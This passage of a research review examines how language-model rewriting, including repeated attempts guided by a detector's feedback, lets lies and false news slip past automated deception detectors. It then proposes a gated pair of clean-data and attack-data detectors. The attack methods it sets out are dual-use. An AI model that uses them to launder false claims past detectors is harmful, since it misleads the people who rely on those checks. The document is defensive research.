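Regression to the mean probably explains only part of the 35.4%. It should reduce the classifier's confidence in the correct label for lies and truths alike, but paraphrasing reduced it by 32 points for lies and only 1 point for truths. Llama's ordinary style apparently also makes texts look more truthful, which lowers that confidence for lies and raises it for truths. If both effects were equally strong in the two groups, each would change confidence by about 16 points. This estimate is rough because confidence can't rise above 100%.

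Llama's success rate then rose from 53.8% to 90.6% over further attempts. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of having more tries, because nobody tested ten plain paraphrases of each lie. If each paraphrase had an independent 35.4% chance of success, ten would get almost 99% of lies past the detector. Real attempts are not independent, since some stories are harder to disguise than others. Still, anyone who can check a detector's answer repeatedly may need very little skill to beat it.

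Rewriting can defeat a detector even when nobody is attacking it. Pfründer and colleagues point out that retelling, translating or summarising a lie might also be enough to make it pass as true. Police officers and lawyers routinely do all three to statements.

### False news and its style

The meta-analysis excludes false news, treating it as a separate field. False-news detectors classify whole articles, and the person who wrote or shared an article may sincerely believe it. Many rely on stylistic differences between reliable and unreliable outlets.

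Early attacks made small changes. Glenski, Ayton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Deception Detection Model Robustness To Linguistic Variation*, altered characters and words in deceptive news and found that the character changes fooled detectors more often. Character-based or mixed ensembles gave the best defence. The misspellings that character changes produce are easy to notice and repair, but a language model can change an article's entire style without misspelling anything.

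In *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, Mehdiyev (2026) had three commercial language models each rewrite 1,000 false political articles once, with instructions to change the style and keep the factual claim. Three language-model judges then checked the results, and Mehdiyev kept the 906 articles whose false claim remained in all three versions.

Mehdiyev measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most false articles and rarely flags real ones. The score of DeBERTa, a fine-tuned language model, fell from 0.985 to 0.738 on articles rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score of a simpler detector based on word frequencies never fell below 0.936, although that of another detector using the same kind of word frequencies fell further. The language model whose rewrites lowered the score most differed between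 detectors, so testing with rewrites from only one model could make a detector look safer than it is.

The detectors had been trained on articles from 2016 and 2017, with false stories from highly partisan sites and real ones from mainstream outlets. All three language models shortened the sentences by about 30% and removed about half of the exclamation marks and between 35% and 50% of words such as "definitely". These changes removed much of what distinguished the partisan sites from ordinary reporting but left the false claims in place.

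### Neutral and sensational rewriting

Changing only the emotional tone of an article can defeat a detector. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, made false articles more positive and real ones more negative. On 90 political articles, the F1 score of RoBERTa, another fine-tuned language model, fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on a scale of 100.

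They then tested each tone separately, using the language model LLaMA-3.1 as a detector without any extra training. Their counts for 1,584 articles of celebrity news, half of them false, give these results:

| Tone of all articles | False articles caught | Real articles accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 80% | 57% |
| Neutral | 25% | 80% | 52% |
| Positive | 55% | 49% | 52% |
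| Negative | 64% | 46% | 55% |

The detector was poor even before the rewriting, but it clearly tends to accept neutral articles and reject emotional ones. Neutral and positive rewriting reduced overall accuracy by about the same amount but had opposite effects on the errors, so overall accuracy alone doesn't show the difference. Someone spreading a false story would choose the neutral version, while someone trying to discredit a real story would make it emotional.

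The neutral rewrites also seem to have kept the facts best. An expert compared 30 articles with their rewritten versions, ten for each tone, and found no factual changes in the neutral ones. Three of the ten negative versions changed facts, mostly by altering quotations.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*. They tested three small open language models as detectors on three datasets and found that sensational and emotional rewriting caused nearly all of the decline in the detectors' performance. Neutral and objective rewriting had little effect, and slightly raised accuracy on celebrity news.

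The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence over real and false articles together. Neutral rewriting can make a detector miss more false articles but also accept more real ones, and these effects can offset each other in the combined results. The rewriting also differed, since all of Singh and colleagues' neutral and sensational versions came from GPT-3.5, an older language model whose sensational articles may be unusually similar to one another. Both studies fit the view that these detectors are more likely to classify an article as true when its tone is sober.

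A detector that relies on style will tend to get both false and real articles wrong if an attacker rewrites each kind in the style associated with the other. Singh and colleagues used test sets in which false articles imitate CNN or The New York Times and real ones imitate tabloids. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the most damaging test set reduced accuracy to between 31% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

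The detectors' confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. On one dataset, LLaMA-3 was 86.9% accurate on the original articles, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was less than 2 percentage points. Across the attacked sets, the gap grew to about 33 points. As with the clean-data image model of Bai and colleagues, a gate therefore can't rely on a detector's high confidence as a sign that the input is unaltered.

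Singh and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may depend less on style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a small test of four newer models on 50 real entertainment articles, before and after rewriting in the style of harder news. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly labelled one original and two rewritten articles as fake. Gemini 3 Flash made no errors before the rewriting and one after it, DeepSeek-V3.2 made five each time, and GPT-5.2 went from 11 to 16. Most labels stayed the same, which is mildly encouraging, but because all 50 articles were real, the test doesn't show whether these models would catch a false story written in a sober style.

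## Building the pair and the gate for deceptive text

Rewriting by a language model can remove most of a lie detector's accuracy, so it seems worth adding a second model trained on rewritten text and a gate to choose between the two. There appears to be no published test of this complete design on lies, rumours or false news, though one may exist in related fields such as spam or fake reviews. The design described here is therefore a proposal, though researchers have tested its parts separately, mostly on other kinds of text.

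### The closest test

*Adapters Mixup* (Nguyen and Le, 2024) combines two models using a weight that changes from text to text. The models share one frozen language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be as little as 0.1% of the total. One adapter is trained on clean texts and the other on attacked texts. Nguyen and Le used five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. None of the five is about deception.

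The weight depends on the entropy of the predictions, which measures how unsure a model is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have one of 0.67. Nguyen and Le record the lowest and highest entropy of the clean-data model on 100 clean training texts. The attack-data model's weight for a new text is then

α = (H − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

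If the recorded range runs from 0.01 to 0.69, the confident prediction gives an α of about 0.07 and the unsure one gives about 0.98. The system makes a second estimate from the attack-data model's entropy and averages the two. It uses the result to average the adapters' parameters, not their predictions, so the margin lemma doesn't apply.

The table gives the results for RoBERTa, averaged over the five tasks and four attacks that swap words:

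| System | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-data adapter alone | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Attack-data adapter alone | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| One model trained on both kinds of text | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Both adapters, equal weights | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Both adapters, weights from entropy | 91.6% | 71.4% |

Compared with equal weights, the variable weight added 1.0 point on clean texts and 4.7 on attacked ones. With BERT, the gains were 0.8 and 1.8 points. The benefit also extended to unfamiliar attacks. When the attack-data adapter had trained only on altered characters, the RoBERTa system reached 61.6% under TextFooler, compared with 46.8% for the clean-data adapter alone.

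However, these attacks seem to have been weak. The clean-data adapter kept about half of its accuracy, whereas TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 11.5% when it attacked BERT directly. The altered texts were probably fixed sets that were not generated against the finished system.

Entropy is also a convenient signal for this particular kind of attack, because TextFooler stops as soon as the prediction changes, which tends to leave the text just across the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. But the detectors that Singh and colleagues tested stayed confident in their wrong answers about restyled news, so a gate for deceptive text needs other signals.

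### Training the attack-data model

PGD is hard to apply to text because a small change to the numbers that represent a word rarely produces the numbers for another word. Developers usually alter the training texts with an attack program or a language model instead, then add the altered copies to the training data with their original labels.

Cristescu and Spînu (2026) did this for news in *A Comprehensive Approach to Fake News Detection with Adversarial Training and Model Explainability*. They first trained RoBERTa on a collection of about 85,000 articles, and it reached an F1 score of 0.995. They then attacked it with TextFooler and two similar programs, PWWS and TextBugger. Each program attacked 800 test articles. TextFooler reversed the prediction for 686, PWWS for 644 and TextBugger for 540. The programs replaced an average of 34 words per article.

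The two researchers trained the model further on 11,000 articles, half of them originals and half altered copies of the same articles. Its F1 score was then 0.99 on both the original test articles and the test set that included altered ones. Taken at face value, this would make a pair unnecessary, since one model classifies both original and altered articles almost perfectly.

But they do not report a new attack on the retrained model. The altered test articles came from the same three programs, which leave recognisable traces. For example, the programs replaced "said" more than 700 times, often with "aforesaid".

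The choice of altered articles also allows a shortcut. Cristescu and Spînu kept only those that the original model misclassified, so a model could score well by recognising the alteration and reversing the original model's answer. It would fail on altered articles that the original model had classified correctly. The same shortcut might explain why Nguyen and Le's attack-data adapter did so badly on clean texts. A developer can remove the shortcut by keeping unsuccessful attacks in the training data.

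A language model can also serve as the attacker during training. *RADAR* (2026), unrelated to Lapid and colleagues' image method of the same name, trains a false-news detector against a rewriter. The detector's decisions are turned into written critiques that identify suspicious passages and explain why they look suspicious, and the rewriter uses these critiques in its next attempt. This is close to adversarial training on images, where the attack changes as the model learns. Both sides also look up real news articles, so the detector doesn't have to rely on style alone. The detector improved on false news from a generator not used in training, which the paper describes as initial evidence that it had learned more than the habits of a single attacker.

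Researchers have also combined the votes of several rumour detectors, all trained for robustness. Such a group includes no clean-data model, so a gate could not recover a clean-data model's accuracy on ordinary posts.

Some detectors read the replies to a post as well as the post itself, which gives an attacker another target. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Risk of Evidence Pollution for Malicious Social Text Detection*, had language models rewrite or invent the comments, and invented comments lowered performance by up to 14.4%. A gate that examined only the post would miss this manipulation. One of their defences, called a mixture of experts, splits the comments into groups, makes a prediction from each group and takes a majority vote. It has neither a gate nor an attack-data model. The most effective defence was continued training on mistakes that experts had corrected, but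 it requires a steady supply of corrections.

### When only the lies have rewritten versions

If a language model rewrites only the lies in the attack-data model's training set, that model will learn to treat rewriting as a sign of lying. Rewriting only the lies is an obvious choice, since liars are the ones with a reason to evade detection. But suppose the set contains 1,000 true statements, 500 unaltered lies and 500 rewritten lies. The rule "rewritten means false" is then correct for all 500 rewritten statements, so training will favour it over subtler signs of lying.

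In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), Su, Zhuo and colleagues trained detectors on real articles by people, false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the larger version of RoBERTa caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's false articles and 78.0% of the human ones. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. The detector classified only 24.2% of the paraphrases as real, compared with 80.9% of real articles in their human wording.

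Su and colleagues repeated the test with ten networks on two collections of news. At first, the detectors accepted between 24% and 60% of the paraphrased real articles. After such articles were added to the training data, they accepted between 88% and 97%. In 19 of the 20 cases, the detectors also caught more of the false articles written by people, probably because they could no longer rely on the shortcut. The comparison leaves out false articles written by ChatGPT and real articles written by people, so accuracy on either could have fallen.

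An ordinary test will not reveal the problem if the test data have the same gap. *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025) deals with "pink slime", low-quality content that poses as local news. Its detector's F1 score fell to 49% when a language model had modified the pink-slime articles, so the researchers trained it further on a mix that included modified articles. But the genuine local news in their test kept its human wording. A detector that had learned to reject everything a language model had modified would pass that test easily.

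The remedy is to rewrite true and false texts at the same rate and with the same instructions. If the lies get the instruction "make this sound truthful" and the truths get "improve the grammar", a classifier can learn to tell the two instructions apart. Honest people also want to be believed, so it is realistic to use the "sound truthful" instruction on true statements.

### Signs that someone has rewritten a text

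Disagreement between classifiers is one good sign of a word-swap attack. In *SEPP*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) compare the classifier under attack with several others. In one example, the PWWS attack changed two words in a negative film review, and the attacked classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.68. Four other classifiers gave it 0.11, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.33. A small network uses the four differences from the attacked classifier's probability, and the number of classifiers that disagree with it, to predict whether it has made a mistake. If so, the system uses the average of the other four, which is 0.22 for "positive" in this example.

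On film reviews, this raised accuracy under attack from 22.9% to 94.0%, with 96.6% on clean reviews. Most of the gain came from including classifiers that the attack had not targeted, since averaging all five gave 92.6% under attack and 95.0% on clean reviews.

A fine-tuned BERT model, which reads the text directly, recognised PWWS's altered reviews with 92.7% accuracy. But PWWS constantly reuses the same substitutions, and when Nguyen-Son and colleagues allowed no substitution to recur, BERT's accuracy fell to 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Their own method, which does not take the words as input, still reached 89.6%. A gate that learns the substitutions typical of one attack program may therefore be useless against another.

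Two models can assign very different probabilities even when they predict the same class. In *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022), both models misclassify an altered review as negative, but the method still flags it because their probabilities differ so much. If a clean-data model and an attack-data model are already running, comparing their probabilities would take almost no extra computation.

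Disagreement between the two models is much less useful for lies, because lie detectors often disagree about unaltered statements. Suppose the clean-data model is right on 78% of unaltered statements, the attack-data model is right on 65%, and their errors are independent. They then disagree on 42% of those statements. If their accuracies on rewritten statements are 46% and 70%, they disagree on 52% of those, so disagreement gives a gate very little help in telling rewritten statements from unaltered ones.

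*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) tests how fragile the prediction is. Its method replaces random words with synonyms, classifies many of the resulting versions and checks whether their combined vote matches the original prediction. The method worked fairly well even against an attacker who could target the detector, and the paper suggests that the randomness made good alterations harder to find. Carlini and Wagner eventually defeated a randomised detector for images, so one such test is not enough to show that the method is robust. There is also less reason to expect fragility when a language model has reworded a whole statement, because the prediction no longer depends on a few odd words.

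The most relevant evidence comes from the rewritten stories that Pfründer and colleagues collected from people and Llama. The researchers described each text with 30 measurements, such as the number of sentences, the share of nouns and the readability, and trained simple classifiers to tell originals from rewrites. Every original stayed in the same part of the data as its rewrites, so the classifiers could not succeed by remembering a story. Overall accuracy was about 80%. For the simpler of the two classifiers, logistic regression, the results by type of rewriter were:

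| Who rewrote the text | Rewrites recognised | Originals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People and Llama together | 78% | 19% |
| People only | 73% | 33% |
| Llama only | 100% | 0% |

Llama's rewriting changed the style of the texts much more than human rewriting did. Its versions scored about 35 points lower than the originals on a standard readability scale, compared with 10 points lower for the human versions. Llama also raised the share of nouns by 4 percentage points, while people hardly changed it.

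The perfect score comes from only 114 test texts and a single language model. The originals were casual stories, some with typing errors, so a careful writer's unaided prose might be mistaken for rewritten text. Llama's rewrites were meant to fool a lie detector, not to hide that they were rewrites.

More varied training could help with the last problem. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) reports that detectors of joint human and AI writing did much worse on paraphrased text unless they had been trained on paraphrases. Training on one round of paraphrasing gave nearly all of the benefit of training on two.

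### Why a sign of rewriting should not decide the verdict

Honest people also use language models to edit their statements. If a system treated every text that looks rewritten as a lie, then at the overall rates in the table it would accuse 78 of every 100 honest people who had used a model to edit their statements, and 19 of every 100 who had changed nothing. If everyone in the first group had used Llama, the first figure could be close to 100.

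Rewriting might still be weak evidence of lying. If liars are twice as likely as honest people to have a statement rewritten, knowing for certain that a statement was rewritten doubles the odds that it is a lie. But that ratio would differ between police interviews, insurance claims and product reviews, and it would change as more people adopted rewriting tools. In a training set, the researcher sets the ratio by choosing what share of the honest and deceptive statements to rewrite.

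The gate should therefore use signs of rewriting only to choose the model. The attack-data model then classifies the statement. Because its training data includes rewritten truths as well as rewritten lies, it has to rely on something other than polish to tell them apart. Honest people who use a language model are still treated differently, because their statements go to a different classifier, which may be wrong more often. A developer should measure false accusations separately for edited and unedited true statements.

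### Putting the parts together

A developer could build the system in six steps:

1. Collect true and false texts with reliable labels, and divide them into training, gate-training and test sets. Keep each text and all its rewrites in the same set.
2. Have several language models and some people rewrite texts of both classes under the same instructions. Keep the rewrites that fail to fool a detector, and reserve at least one language model for testing.
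3. Train the clean-data model on the originals, and the attack-data model on rewrites of both classes together with some originals. Two adapters on one language model would keep the storage small.
4. Train the gate on texts that neither model has seen, with the label "original" or "rewritten" and never "true" or "false". Its inputs can include measurements of style and the difference between the two models' probabilities.
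5. Average the models' probabilities with the gate's weight, and choose the permitted range of weights on held-out data.
6. Attack the finished system with a language model that sees its output after every attempt, and report the results separately for true and false texts.

A minimum weight for the attack-data model protected the image systems because that model was hard to fool. With deceptive text, the minimum protects the system only to the extent that the attack-data model can still detect deception after the text is rewritten, so the sixth step should also include an attack on that model alone.

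### How often rewriting must occur for the gate to help

A short calculation shows when such a system would be worth building. Suppose the gate sends each input to only one model. Let p be the share of inputs that someone has rewritten, honestly or not. The hit rate h is the share of rewritten inputs that the gate sends to the attack-data model, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of original inputs that it sends there. C is the clean-data model's accuracy and A is the attack-data model's, with "orig" marking accuracy on original inputs and "rew" marking accuracy on rewritten ones.

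On originals, the clean-data model answers a share 1 − f of the time and the attack-data model a share f. On rewritten inputs, the attack-data model answers a share h of the time and the clean-data model the rest. The expected accuracy is therefore

(1 − p) · [ (1 − f) · C_orig + f · A_orig ] + p · [ h · A_rew + (1 − h) · C_rew ]

The formula assumes that, within each kind of input, the gate's errors are independent of the models' errors. The example uses these values:

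| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, h | 0.78 | Pfründer and colleagues, rewrites by people and Llama together |
| False-alarm rate, f | 0.19 | The same classifier |
| Clean-data model on originals, C_orig | 0.78 | Pfründer and colleagues, full test set |
| Clean-data model on rewrites, C_rew | 0.46 | Pfründer and colleagues, after Llama's attacks on selected statements |
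| Attack-data model on originals, A_orig | 0.65 | Assumed |
| Attack-data model on rewrites, A_rew | 0.70 | Assumed |

The gated system is right on 75.5% of originals, since 0.81 × 0.78 + 0.19 × 0.65 = 0.755. On rewritten inputs it is right 64.7% of the time, since 0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.46 = 0.647. Overall accuracy then depends on how common rewriting is:

| Share rewritten, p | Clean-data model alone | Attack-data model alone | With the gate |
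|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.4% | 65.3% | 75.0% |
| 30% | 68.4% | 66.5% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 62.0% | 67.5% | 70.1% |
| 80% | 52.4% | 69.0% | 66.9% |

The gate beats the clean-data model when its useful switches gain more than its needless ones lose:

p · h · (A_rew − C_rew) > (1 − p) · f · (C_orig − A_orig)

With these values, that happens when p is above about 12%. The gate also beats the attack-data model as long as p is below about 67%. Its advantage over the better single model peaks at 5 points, when p is about 35%. Outside this range of 12% to 67%, a developer would do better with one model and no gate.

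The figure of 0.46 is the least certain of the measured values, because it covers only statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence before the attack. The earlier figure of about 92% of all lies passing after rewriting allows a rough estimate for the full test set. Accuracy on rewritten truths would be between 70% and 97%, depending on whether rewriting also leads the classifier to accept truths it had wrongly rejected. The clean-data model's overall accuracy would therefore be between 0.38 and 0.51. The lower limit of the useful range would then be between 9% and 14%, and the upper limit between 60% and 72%.

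The example also combines results from a gate tested on rewriting by both people and Llama with results from a clean-data model attacked only by Llama. If Llama does all the rewriting, the gate makes practically no errors, and the system beats both single models whenever the inputs include both original and rewritten statements. If people do all the rewriting, the gate's hit rate is 0.73, its false-alarm rate is 0.33 and the clean-data model's accuracy is 0.48, again on selected statements. With the same assumed attack-data model, the system then beats both single models only when between 21% and 59% of the inputs are rewritten.

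The two assumed values matter even more, and nobody has measured them for lies. If the attack-data model were right on only 55% of rewritten statements, p would have to exceed 26% before the gate beat the clean-data model. Nguyen and Le's single model, trained on both kinds of text, lost only 1.9 points of clean accuracy. If an attack-data model for lies lost 2 points of clean accuracy instead of the assumed 13 and still reached 70% on rewrites, the gate would never beat the better of the two models by more than about 1 point. A developer should therefore train and measure the attack-data model before building anything else.

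The assumption that the gate and the clean-data model make errors independently is also doubtful. A lightly edited text may escape the gate and still contain the signs of lying that the clean-data model uses, which would make the system more accurate than the formula predicts. A deliberate attacker would make it less accurate than predicted, because someone who can keep trying will submit a version that both escapes the gate and fools the clean-data model. If that model were right on only 20% of the rewrites that the gate missed, instead of 46%, the system's accuracy on rewritten statements would fall from 65% to 59%.
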